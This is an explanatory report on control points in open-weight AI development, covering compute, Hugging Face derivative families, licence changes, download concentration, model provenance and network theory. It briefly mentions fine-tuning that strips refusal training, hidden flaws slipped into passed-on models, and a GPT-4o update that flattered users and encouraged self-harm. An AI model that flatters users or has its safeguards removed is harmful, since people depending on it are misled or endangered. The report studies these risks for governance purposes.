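# Points of leverage in distributed and open-weight AI development

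## How open-weight models are made, copied and changed

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights for anyone to download. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds to input. Anyone who has them can run the model, copy it and train it further without asking the developer. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send requests through an application programming interface (API), which returns only the model's answers.

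Open-weight models are less open than open-source ones. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, explains that many releases that developers describe as open leave out the training data or part of the code. Outsiders can then change the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Most of China's leading developers release models this way, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, counted four Chinese models among the five best-performing open-weight models in August 2026.

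The freedom to download and modify open-weight models has had good and bad results. Outside researchers could study the safety of R1, a near-frontier model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, because they could download it. Modified open image models are now the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Both examples come from *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a survey of sixteen unsolved technical problems.

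Anyone who wants to limit the harm has to account for the thousands of people and firms that hold the same model files. The remaining control lies at points of leverage, where one actor can observe or change what many others do. These points are easier to find with an understanding of how a model is made and what happens to it afterwards.

### From chips to users

Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, makes a convenient example.

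The supply chain for open-weight models starts with the chips used to train them, which a few companies design and make. Governments decide who may buy these chips, and data-centre owners install them by the thousand. Chinese developers prefer Western chips when they can get them and otherwise train on weaker Chinese ones at extra cost, according to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* profiles a Chinese data centre in Inner Mongolia that has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, has 170 megawatts of power for its computers and cost an estimated $6.4 billion.

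The developer also gathers text, code and images, breaks them into tokens (fragments about the length of a short word) and decides what to leave out. That decision has lasting effects because, as Casper and colleagues note, knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it.

Moonshot then trained a base model, the kind people use to make other models. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, it has 2.8 trillion parameters (here, another word for weights), of which only 104 billion are active for any one token. The design, a mixture of experts, divides much of the network into 896 blocks and routes each token through 16 of them.

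Up to this point, Moonshot AI controlled everything. It first offered the model only through its own apps and API, and promised to release the weights by 27 July (*Kimi K3*, 2026). In the interval, it settled technical details with hosting partners and the maintainers of open-source software. On 27 July it uploaded the weights to Hugging Face, a site from which people download models, along with a technical report and three pieces of infrastructure code (Lv, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, 2026). Casper and colleagues see a safety use for such an interval, since a developer that notices unexpected uses can still change its plans. The developer can no longer do so once it has uploaded the weights.

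From then on, Moonshot AI's main formal control over outsiders was its licence. Anyone may copy, modify, redistribute or sell K3, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. The licence places a condition on inference providers, companies that run a model on their own computers and sell access to it. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months, it must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. A firm that uses K3 only internally needs no such agreement.

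Companies further down the chain use models in different ways. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) lists users of earlier Kimi models, including the software company Cursor, which used Kimi in building its coding agent Composer 2, and the delivery company DoorDash, which delegates lower-level work to Kimi K2.6. The AI developer Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its model Inkling. This is close to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

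Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop, sorts these actors into model providers, model adapters, hosting services and application developers. It uses non-consensual intimate images as an example of what each can do. The provider can screen its training data, and providers and adapters can both add content filters. A hosting service can enforce its content rules against models tailored to making such images, and an application developer can add detection and a way for users to report abuse. The order varies in practice. Fine-tuning may never happen, or may happen many times, and one company may fill several roles.

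### The arithmetic of making and changing a model

How much equipment each step needs follows from one approximation. Count the work in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each training token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model computes its output, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count.

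The largest Chinese models had taken about 2×10²⁵ FLOP to train as of 20 October 2026, according to an Epoch AI estimate reported by ChinaTalk. A model with K3's 104 billion active parameters would reach that figure after training on about 32 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, roughly the text of several hundred books, would take 6 × (7×10⁹) × 10⁸, or 4.2×10¹⁸ FLOP, about five million times less.

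An H100 can perform at most 9.89×10¹⁴ operations a second. If it sustains 40 per cent of that, a single chip finishes the fine-tuning job in about three hours, while ten thousand chips need about two months for the large run. The large run is only part of what a base model costs, because developers also pay for the experiments that lead up to it. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that most R&D compute spending goes to work other than the final run.

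The figure of 2×10²⁵ is rough. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* estimates compute from parameter and token counts, or from hardware and training time, where developers disclose them, and otherwise from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested the benchmark method on models of known size, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which hardly matters against a ratio of five million.

A better objection is that the comparison sets a giant model against a small one. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from the Japanese project LLM-jp, allows a fairer comparison. It describes a base model of 8.59 billion parameters, close in size to the one in the fine-tuning example. The developers trained it on about 10.5 trillion tokens, which still took about 130,000 times the compute of the fine-tuning job. The table adds an earlier Moonshot model, from the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), and a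 case of distillation.

| Training run | Active parameters | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Chinese base models (Epoch AI estimate) | varies | varies | about 2×10²⁵ |
| Kimi K2, base model | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0×10²⁴ |
| LLM-jp-4 8B, base model | 8.59 billion | 10.5 trillion | 5.4×10²³ |
| Distilling DeepSeek-R1 into a 32-billion-parameter model | 32 billion | 4 billion | 7.7×10²⁰ |
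| Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model | 7 billion | 100 million | 4.2×10¹⁸ |

The distillation row shows how much a modest run can add when a good base model already exists. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the data needed to distil DeepSeek-R1 at around 4 billion tokens. A 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 94.3 per cent on the mathematics test MATH, against 97.3 for R1 itself, and 62.1 per cent against 71.5 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Smaller versions did worse, and the one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 33.8 per cent on GPQA. All of them started from weights that Alibaba had already trained. Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably narrows a tenfold gap in computing power without closing it. In 2025, for example, Anthropic, the American maker of the closed Claude models, spent over ten times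 as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI together.

So making a competitive base model takes a large facility, but modifying one does not. Modifying K3, one of the largest open models, still requires buying or renting a server with several high-end chips, because its weights, which Moonshot stores at four bits each, fill about 1.4 terabytes, far more than one chip can hold. Full fine-tuning takes several times more memory than the weights alone. Training an adapter, a small add-on file that changes a model's behaviour without replacing its weights, needs less memory. The amount of computation is modest, at about 6×10¹⁹ FLOP for 100 million tokens.

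### Three kinds of dispersal

People who speak of "decentralised" AI may mean any of three arrangements, and the differences matter for control.

"Distributed" AI development often means that many people modify one released model. By March 2026, Hugging Face held over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. A derivative is a model made from another by fine-tuning it, adding an adapter, compressing it or merging it with another model. The people who make derivatives need not know one another, and nobody coordinates them, but much of their work builds on a small number of base models.

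A single firm may also spread one training run over several data centres, because no one site has enough chips or electricity. One company still controls the run, so a regulator can contact that company and inspect its several large sites. China has built a network that could serve such runs. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* describes links between computing centres in 40 cities and repeats a claim that the network achieves 98 per cent of the efficiency of a single data centre. Introl sells data-centre services, and the claim deserves caution until someone shows a large model trained on the network.

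In the rarest arrangement, strangers pool their computers over the internet for a single training run. No participant owns enough hardware to train the model alone, and there may be no large building to find. Slow connections used to make this impractical, but training methods that need far less communication between machines have made it somewhat more practical.

A measure that works for one arrangement can have no effect on the others. Restrictions on chip sales hinder a firm that needs ten thousand processors but barely affect a person who needs one for three hours. Deleting harmful derivatives from a repository does not affect a company that trains across five sites and publishes no weights. The arrangements also follow one another, because once a model is released, anyone else can modify it, regardless of who trained it or where.

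### Why nobody can recall published weights

A developer can withdraw a closed model but cannot recall weights it has published, as two OpenAI releases show. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. A few months later, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which Hugging Face users were downloading over 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If testers had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have changed or deleted the copies they had already downloaded. Each download is a complete set of files that works without a connection to the developer, and its owner can pass it on.

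Withdrawal still has some effect. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a model becomes much less accessible when services stop offering it. The effect is probably stronger for K3, because most people cannot run 1.4 terabytes of weights at home and rely on someone else to host them. A 7-billion-parameter model fits on a good desktop computer, so people can run it without a hosting service.

In principle, a model's licence still applies after someone downloads the model. Özcan and colleagues doubt that licences restrain users much in practice, and cite allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes although Meta's terms forbade it. To enforce a licence, a developer must learn of the breach and then find a court with jurisdiction over whoever committed it.

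Learning of the breach is often the harder part. The operator of an API can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and close accounts. The developer of a downloaded model sees little beyond a download count. Inference providers can see how their customers use a model, and Partnership on AI rates their ability to monitor use as highly as that of application developers, but a provider may choose not to monitor it. Featherless, which hosts K3, advertises that it keeps no logs of prompts or answers. The model's developer learns even less about copies that companies run on their own machines.

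The ancestry of even a well-known model can stay hidden for a time. Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, with partial funding from a government programme. Its configuration files revealed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Researchers can sometimes infer a model's ancestry from its weights. But Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping the ancestry of every model on Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of pairwise comparisons, and those methods do not yet handle models merged from several parents. Casper and colleagues also read the documentation for the most-downloaded 2025 model from each of ten leading organisations and found no mention of techniques for tracing a model after release.

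Safety measures also weaken as models are copied and changed. Users can leave out a filter that the developer supplies to check requests and answers. Fine-tuning can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, and people have already produced thousands of text models with their safeguards disabled. Özcan and colleagues describe evidence that well-meaning users also weaken a model's safety training without noticing. After a model has passed between people in several countries, any of them may have added a hidden flaw, and it becomes hard to say who should be held responsible for the harm.

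### Five questions about a point of leverage

Points of leverage differ a good deal in strength, and five questions help to tell the strong ones from the weak.

1. How concentrated is it? Few firms can pay for a run of 2×10²⁵ FLOP, whereas anyone with a rented chip and an afternoon can fine-tune a small model. The fewer the actors at a given step, the fewer a government or company has to persuade or compel.
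2. What can someone see from it? A data-centre owner sees its customers and their power consumption, and may have no idea what they are training. An inference provider could read every prompt, if it kept them.
3. Who has authority over it? Knowledge of a problem is useless to someone who has no right to act on it. Moonshot can sue a large host that ignores its licence, and a government can give orders, though mostly within its own borders.
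4. How fast does a substitute appear? Displacement, the move of an activity to another place after someone blocks it in one, is quick where the thing in question is a file. Another site can host the same weights almost at once. A large cluster of chips may take years to replace.
5. Does it act before or after copies exist? Before release, one decision by the developer, or by someone with power over the developer, settles the matter for every later user. Afterwards each measure reaches only the copies that pass through a particular host, repository or application, and the rest stay in use.

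## The family tree of models on Hugging Face

A person who uploads a derivative model to Hugging Face can name its parent, which the site stores as a tag. The tags distinguish fine-tuned models, adapters, compressed copies and merges. Following them from child to parent eventually leads to a root, a model with no recorded parent. If most derivatives lead back to a few roots, the developers of those roots may have some influence over everyone who builds on them.

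### Rebuilding the tree from tags

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses metadata from all 1.86 million public models on Hugging Face to link each recorded parent to its children. IBM's language model Granite 3.1 had one of the smaller families, with 146 derivatives over five generations. Eighteen of them derived directly from IBM's model, five by fine-tuning and thirteen by compression, and only two of the eighteen had children of their own.

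Many families are wide and shallow, with one root and many direct children, although the longest chains run to nearly forty generations. A merged model has two or more parents, so a family with merges is not a tree in the mathematical sense. Merges are still rare, but Laufer and colleagues expect that nearly all the models on the site could join into one network if merges became common.

Two models fine-tuned from the same parent resemble each other more than either resembles the parent, according to a comparison of the terms in their metadata that gave more weight to rare terms. Random changes would give the opposite result, because two siblings would differ by two sets of changes and a parent and child by only one. The people who fine-tune models must therefore tend to change the descriptions in the same direction. The comparison doesn't measure how the models behave. Software that fills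 in the same tags for every fine-tuned model could produce much of the pattern, and about 30 per cent of derivatives have documentation labelled as automatically generated.

### A few roots, most of the descendants

*Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) found that 161 root models accounted for 98,436 of the 109,211 Hugging Face models it traced, or 90.1 per cent. That is an average of about 600 descendants per root. The study began with 3,859 applications on Hugging Face, about half of which listed the models they used. Those lists yielded 2,975 models, and a program followed the fine-tuning links up and down from each one to find the rest.

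The sample started from models that people build into applications, which probably raises that percentage. Such models tend to be popular and have large families, while an obscure model that nobody used or fine-tuned had little chance of entering the sample, which covers about 6 per cent of the site. The figure therefore describes the families of models used in applications. Those are the families that matter for many questions about control, but the figure does not show that 90 per cent of all models on Hugging Face descend from 161 models.

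Derivatives are also very unevenly distributed in other samples. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) left out the oldest models, whose upload dates are misleading, and found that 52 of 4,121 models accounted for 80 per cent of fine-tuned derivatives. Counting by developer would show even more concentration. Laufer and colleagues treat two sizes of Qwen1.5 as the roots of separate families because neither is the other's parent, although Alibaba made both.

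### From Mistral to Llama to Qwen

A count of all descendants mixes old and new models, so it cannot show which developers are central now. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) follows about 1,500 leading open language models and records each month which of them are listed as parents of new derivatives. Alibaba's Qwen models were the parents of 1 per cent of new derivatives in January 2024 and 69 per cent in February 2026. The share of Meta's Llama models peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024 and then fell to 11 per cent.

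The 69 per cent figure covers only the month in which Alibaba released Qwen3.5. Lambert and Brand put Qwen's usual share between May 2025 and March 2026 at 40 per cent or more, growing slowly, with Llama and Google's Gemma at about 10 per cent each. Spam can also distort a single month's figure. Lambert and Brand exclude derivatives with five or fewer downloads, but an odd result for June 2024 still turned out to be mostly spam. The 40 per cent figure is safer to use, and it still puts Alibaba far ahead of everyone else.

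Llama had replaced the French company Mistral's models as the favourite. In December 2023, Mistral's models were the parents of 57 per cent of new derivatives. The lead passed from Mistral to Meta and then to Alibaba in less than two years, and no government or court forced either change. People started building on newer models that suited them better.

Derivatives are concentrated in a few model families, and the leading family changes over time. If a government had persuaded Meta to change its models in the summer of 2024, it would have influenced nearly half of new derivatives, compared with about a tenth in early 2026. Any measure aimed at the current leader therefore needs a way to reach the developers its users switch to.

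How quickly an individual model loses its appeal is harder to say. Bhandari and colleagues borrowed a formula that describes how scientific papers gather citations:

c(t) = exp(λ × Φ((ln t − μ) / σ)) − 1

Here c(t) is the number of fine-tuned derivatives t months after a model's release, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 over time. μ sets how soon interest peaks, σ sets how long it lasts, and λ measures how attractive the model is compared with others. As Φ approaches 1, the total levels off at exp(λ) − 1, so a model with a λ of 5 would end up with about 147 derivatives.

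The formula fits most models reasonably well after the fact, but its forecasts have been poor. Bhandari and colleagues used twenty days of data to predict that DeepSeek-R1 would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. Lambert and Brand counted 24.8 million in May 2026, more than a year later. A model also does not necessarily lose popularity when its developer loses interest. Llama has continued to account for about a tenth of new derivatives even though Meta has released few models since early 2025.

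### Licences loosen on the way down

The tags also record each model's licence, so researchers can check whether a developer's terms carry over when people copy and change its models. Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 links between parent and child models and found that the licence changed in about 48,000 of them (14.98 per cent).

Licence changes have a clear direction. For each pair among the twenty most common licences, the study checked which way uploaders switched more often, then looked for the single ordering, from upstream to downstream, that agreed with as many of these directions as possible. The best ordering matched 132 of 140 directions, where random switching would have given roughly half, and 84 per cent of the individual changes. Company licences for Gemma and Llama sit near the upstream end. Apache 2.0, which lets people do almost anything with a model, sits further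 downstream, as do copyleft licences, which let people share and change a work if they pass on the same freedoms.

Some of these switches appear to breach the parent's terms. Google requires anyone who passes on a Gemma derivative to include its agreement, which forbids uses such as sexual chatbots. Uploaders who change the licence on a Gemma derivative most often choose Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains such a rule. Others take a model released only for non-commercial use and relabel it with the MIT licence, which permits its sale.

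Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers feel more pressure to be open than fear of legal action. Carelessness could also explain many of the licence changes, since an uploader may pick a familiar licence from a menu without reading the parent model's. The 15 per cent is not a rate of violations, because some owners relicense their own work, some permissive licences allow the change, and a few switches make the terms stricter.

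Whatever the uploader's motive, the new license label misleads later users. An uploader cannot give away rights that Google kept, but someone who finds a model marked Apache 2.0 has no obvious reason to look two generations back for a ban on sexual content. A parent model's documentation is also, on average, about twice as long as its child's. The original terms may still have legal force, but many users of later models will never have seen them.

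### Counting downloads

A model with few derivatives may still have millions of users, so some researchers measure influence by downloads. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads. That left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads.

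Old models still looked far more popular than they were, because automated software keeps downloading them. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, downloads a small Meta model whenever its developers test their code. For their main results, Longpre and colleagues therefore counted only downloads made within a year of a model's creation.

They then calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to measure market concentration by adding up the squares of all the market shares. Ten developers with 10 per cent each give 10 × 0.1², or 0.1. If one developer has 91 per cent and the other nine have 1 per cent each, the index is about 0.83. Concentration fell sharply after 2022, when Google, Meta and OpenAI lost the 40 to 60 per cent of downloads they had together held and thousands of hobbyists began adapting image models. It started to rise again in 2025. DeepSeek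 and Qwen together took 14 per cent of recent downloads.

That is far below the dominance that Lambert and Brand describe, partly because Longpre and colleagues include image, speech and classification models as well as language models. Another reason is how downloads are credited. A download of a compressed Qwen model can be credited to Alibaba or to whoever made the copy. If uploaders get the credit, the leader for models created between August 2024 and August 2025 is lmstudio-community, with 16.4 per cent. This group trains no base models and converts other people's into formats that run well on ordinary computers. Together with two similar groups, it accounts for over 22 per cent of recent downloads.

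These repackagers have some power of their own, since many people download models from them. A repackager could refuse to convert a dangerous model or attach a warning to it. But conversion takes little computing power, and anyone else with the original weights could convert the model soon afterwards.

For recent data, Lambert and Brand use a cruder count that treats every request for a model file as a download. Automated tests and bots inflate this count, especially for small models. It also undercounts use through large companies, because a bank may download a model once and serve it to all its staff, and cloud companies keep their own copies. One download can therefore represent a nightly software test or tens of thousands of users.

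The paper responds that other usage data show the same trends. That seems right for countries, since Chinese models also overtook American ones on OpenRouter, which routes customers' requests to inference providers. But the measures disagree for individual developers, as the table shows.

| What researchers count | Leader | Share | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New derivatives of leading language models | Qwen | 69% (usually 40% or more) | February 2026 | Lambert and Brand |
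| Downloads of language models with over 250 billion parameters | DeepSeek | 47% | to early 2026 | Lambert and Brand |
| Text processed by open models on OpenRouter | DeepSeek | 31.1% | January 2026 | Lambert and Brand |
| Downloads of new models of all kinds, by uploader | lmstudio-community | 16.4% | August 2024 to August 2025 | Longpre and colleagues |

Leadership can change even faster on OpenRouter than among derivatives. Meta's share of the text processed there fell from 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to zero by August. A single model that the phone maker Xiaomi released in December 2025 had 27.2 per cent by the next month. These figures cover only the ten most-used open models each month, so the zero slightly overstates Meta's decline. Longpre and colleagues distrust OpenRouter altogether, arguing that it has few customers and that they favour models with no API elsewhere.

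The measure should depend on the purpose. Someone worried about flaws that pass from a parent model to its children should look at derivatives. Figures on hosted use are more relevant to the misuse of very large models, which most people can only reach through a host.

### Bottlenecks among firms

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) draws the network with organisations, rather than models, as the nodes. Starting from 36 model developers, the researchers' software ran Google searches for each month since November 2022. A language model then extracted every relationship it found in the resulting news articles, press releases and blogs, recording who supplies, funds, owns or regulates whom. After cleaning, the map had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. The researchers checked 50 relationships by hand and confirmed every detail of 45. Of the other five, four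 had sources that were no longer available and one had the wrong status.

To find bottlenecks, an algorithm first sorted the organisations into communities that deal mostly with one another. The next step was to count each firm's partners in other communities. A firm with many such partners is a potential bottleneck, because its failure could disrupt several parts of the industry at once. In computing hardware, Nvidia has 165 of these outside partners, and AMD is next with 48. In the models part of the map, OpenAI leads with 213, followed by Google and Anthropic. Hugging Face has 56.

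A different calculation ranks organisations by whether they mostly supply others or mostly buy from them. The Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC is at the top, while American government agencies and companies such as Uber are near the bottom.

The two rankings show why the number of partners a firm has is a weak guide to how hard it is to replace. TSMC has only 27 outside partners in the hardware network, fewer than Intel, yet many chip designers depend on its factories. A firm with few customers can still be hard to replace if they have no other supplier, whereas a firm with many is easy to replace if they could all switch next month. The map does not measure how long a replacement would take.

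The map also misses most of what happens on Hugging Face. Alibaba's models have more new derivatives than any other developer's, yet Alibaba is not among the ten leading bridges in the models network. People who fine-tune Qwen sign no contract and issue no press release, so news searches find little about them. The sources are public and mostly in English, and Moonshot AI was not among the 36 developers that the searches started from. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage is best around large model developers. For chips and closed models, where companies announce their deals, the map is a reasonable first guide to where pressure might work, but the tags are a better guide for open-weight models.

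### Missing parents and hidden ones

Those tags depend on honest and careful uploaders. Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, studied models that handle both images and text, using the same snapshot of Hugging Face as Laufer and colleagues. About 60 per cent of the releases had no recorded parent. Some may be true roots. But many models of this kind use an existing language model as their core, as Cebrian notes, so many of these apparent founders probably have unrecorded ancestors.

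A model's weights contain evidence of its ancestry. Two models trained separately from random starting values have unrelated weights, even if they share a design. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly. So if two models' weights match closely layer by layer, one model very probably descends from the other, or both descend from a common parent. The distance between them is the same in either direction, so telling parent from child requires upload dates or other clues.

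An easier first step is to read the configuration file, which lists details such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. A fine-tuned model normally shares these with its parent. Such files revealed the origin of Rakuten AI 3.0, and Laufer and colleagues suggest adding them to future maps. A matching design narrows the search, but separate developers can use the same design, so the weights are better proof.

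Comparing weights has limits beyond its cost and its difficulty with merged models. Heavy further training makes a model's weights less similar to those of the model it was built from. Distillation leaves no resemblance to the teacher, because the student's weights come from a different model. For example, a weight comparison would trace the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers only to Alibaba. The method also requires the weights, which a company that sells access to a modified model does not have to publish.

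Cursor released its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026, presenting it as its own and not mentioning a base model. According to vc.ru's *Cursor выпустил модель Composer 2*, a user called Fynn set up a server to display the requests Cursor's software sent. Cursor had blocked this for the previous Composer but not yet for the new one. The requests contained the name "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast", which pointed to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

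A researcher at Moonshot then tested Composer 2 from outside and reported that it split text into tokens exactly as Kimi K2.5 does. The researcher accused Cursor of ignoring the licence and paying nothing, and later deleted the post. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot's staff with the discovery, but eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that users noticed first.

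Cursor soon confirmed it. Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy* reports that a Cursor vice-president said about a quarter of the total computation went into the Kimi weights and the rest into Cursor's own training. A co-founder called the omission "a miss". Moonshot's official account then said that Cursor had used the model under an authorised commercial arrangement through Fireworks, an inference provider. The researcher who complained either did not know about this arrangement or did not think it was enough.

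Composer 2 is missing from the family trees described above because Cursor never uploaded it. A user identified its parent only because Cursor had left a revealing name in its software and had not yet blocked the method they used. A company that renamed the model and hid its traffic would be much harder to catch. Nobody knows how many have done so. The companies best able to hide a parent model are often those with the most customers, so the public tree probably omits some of the most widely used derived models.

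Cursor's figures also show that a derivative can take more computation to train than its parent. If the Kimi weights account for a quarter of the computation, Cursor's own training used three times as much as Kimi's. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) reports that Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, started from the same Kimi weights, and that Cursor's own training made up 85 per cent of the computation. Training on that scale needs a lot of hardware, so controls on computing power may affect a company like Cursor.

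### What a base model's developer can do to its descendants

The developer has the most influence before release, when it chooses the training data, the safeguards and the licence. Descendant models inherit some of these choices, though fine-tuning often removes the safeguards. The developer can also require people to accept conditions or give their details before downloading, as Meta does for Llama. This produces a list of the people who downloaded the model from the official page, but not of those who got a copy from one of them.

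After release, the developer can enforce its terms against companies that are large enough to find and worth suing. Moonshot aimed its Kimi K3 licence at such companies. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*, it requires large inference providers to sign a separate agreement, which also covers K3's derivatives. Products in which the model only powers particular features are exempt, so a coding editor like Cursor might well not need one. Any licensee with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must also meet a branding requirement. The K2.5 licence has a clause with the same thresholds, which vc.ru describes as a ban on commercial use, though it may only be a branding requirement. Cursor's revenue of over $2 billion a year would have put it well above the revenue threshold.

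The developer of a base model cannot fix the models derived from it. If Alibaba corrected a flaw in a Qwen model, the makers of derivatives would have to repeat their own training on the new weights, and many would have moved on. Alibaba also could not compile a full list of people to warn, because some derivatives are untagged and some copies are private.

A developer's best tool may be its next release. People moved to Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 in turn because each was worth adopting, and whatever Alibaba builds into a new model reaches those who adopt it. This works only while the developer stays popular, and it leaves the old models in use. A developer can also stop publishing weights, which ends its supply of new base models. If the history of Mistral and Llama is any guide, people who wanted newer models would soon find another supplier.

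A descendant's maker can stop building on the parent model for reasons that have nothing to do with the parent's developer. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, and the DeepLearning.AI article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor is training new models from scratch. In November, two US House committees published a report on Chinese models in American companies. Cursor had told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, according to Faisal (2026), in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*. American politicians could put pressure on Cursor because, unlike most makers of derivatives on Hugging Face, it is an American company with a known name and address.

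## What removing central members does to a network

Pressuring one large company is easier than pressuring thousands of strangers, so if many people rely on a few companies or models, a government can deal with those few and leave everyone else alone.

There is a good case for targeting a network's central members. In many networks a handful of members have most of the connections, so a regulator has few to find. They are often established organisations with money and licences to lose. Any change they make also reaches people the regulator could never have identified. Police forces, card companies and governments have tried this approach on other networks. The results depend heavily on what members get from the centre and how soon they can get it elsewhere.

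### Counting ties and counting routes

Network researchers draw each member as a node and each relationship as a tie. The simplest measure of a member's importance is degree, the number of ties it has. Betweenness measures how many of the shortest routes between other members run through this one. The two can favour different members, as in this network of seven people who can pass messages only along the lines:

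```
A             F
| \         / |
|  C - D - E  |
| /         \ |
B             G
```

| Member | Degree | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, F and G | 2 each | 0 each |
| C and E | 3 each | 8 each |
| D | 2 | 9 |

C and E have the most ties. D has only two, the same as A, but all nine routes between someone on the left and someone on the right pass through D. C scores eight because A and B each need C to reach D, E, F and G. In larger networks a pair may have several equally short routes, and a member on only some of them gets partial credit:

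betweenness of v = sum over all pairs s, t of σ(s,t | v) / σ(s,t)

Here σ(s,t) is the number of shortest routes between s and t, and σ(s,t | v) is the number of those that pass through v.

If A leaves, the other six can still reach one another, but if D leaves, the remaining six split into two groups of three, and nine of their fifteen pairs lose contact. The choice of measure matters less in a star, where one member is tied to everyone and the others have no ties to one another. *Using social network analysis to combat organized crime* explains that the central member of a star comes first on both measures.

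### Random losses and targeted ones

Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, compared two artificial networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, they placed the links at random, so most nodes had about four. In the other, nodes joined one at a time and preferred partners that already had many links. The chance that a newcomer linked to node i was

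kᵢ / Σkⱼ

where kᵢ is the number of links node i already had and the sum covers every node. A node with 40 links was therefore ten times as likely to gain the next one as a node with 4. This process produces a few hubs and a great many nodes with one or two links more than the minimum.

The researchers then removed nodes, either at random or starting with the most connected, and measured the average length of the shortest routes between the remaining nodes. In the network with hubs, losing 5 per cent of nodes at random made no difference, because random removal mostly hits nodes with few connections. Losing the most connected 5 per cent doubled the average length. Once about 18 per cent of the most connected nodes had gone, the network broke into small pieces. The network without hubs broke up after losing about 28 per cent of its nodes, and it hardly mattered which ones were removed.

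Real networks were even more fragile. On a map of the internet with 6,209 nodes, removing the most connected 2.5 per cent more than tripled the average route length, while removing 2.5 per cent at random had no effect. Removing the most connected 3 per cent or so, fewer than 200 nodes, broke the network into disconnected pieces.

These figures may overstate how well a network can be governed through its centre, because the remaining nodes in these tests neither build new links nor take a lost hub's place. The tests also measure only whether nodes can still reach each other, which matters a great deal on the internet but much less among people who do not need to communicate.

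Not every illicit network has a fragile centre, either. The Brazilian Federal Police raided a dark-web forum for child sexual abuse material between 2014 and 2016, and da Cunha, MacCarron and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing police topological efficiency in a major sting operation*, used the data to reconstruct who viewed whose posts. Only 7.4 per cent of users shared relevant material. Even among these users, police would have had to remove about 60 per cent to break up the network completely. The arrests damaged its connections about as much as random removals would have.

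### Using a hub without removing it

A government often gains more by using a hub than by shutting it down. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes two ways states use the hubs of the world economy. A state can collect information that passes through a hub (the "panopticon effect") or make the hub refuse service to someone (the "chokepoint effect").

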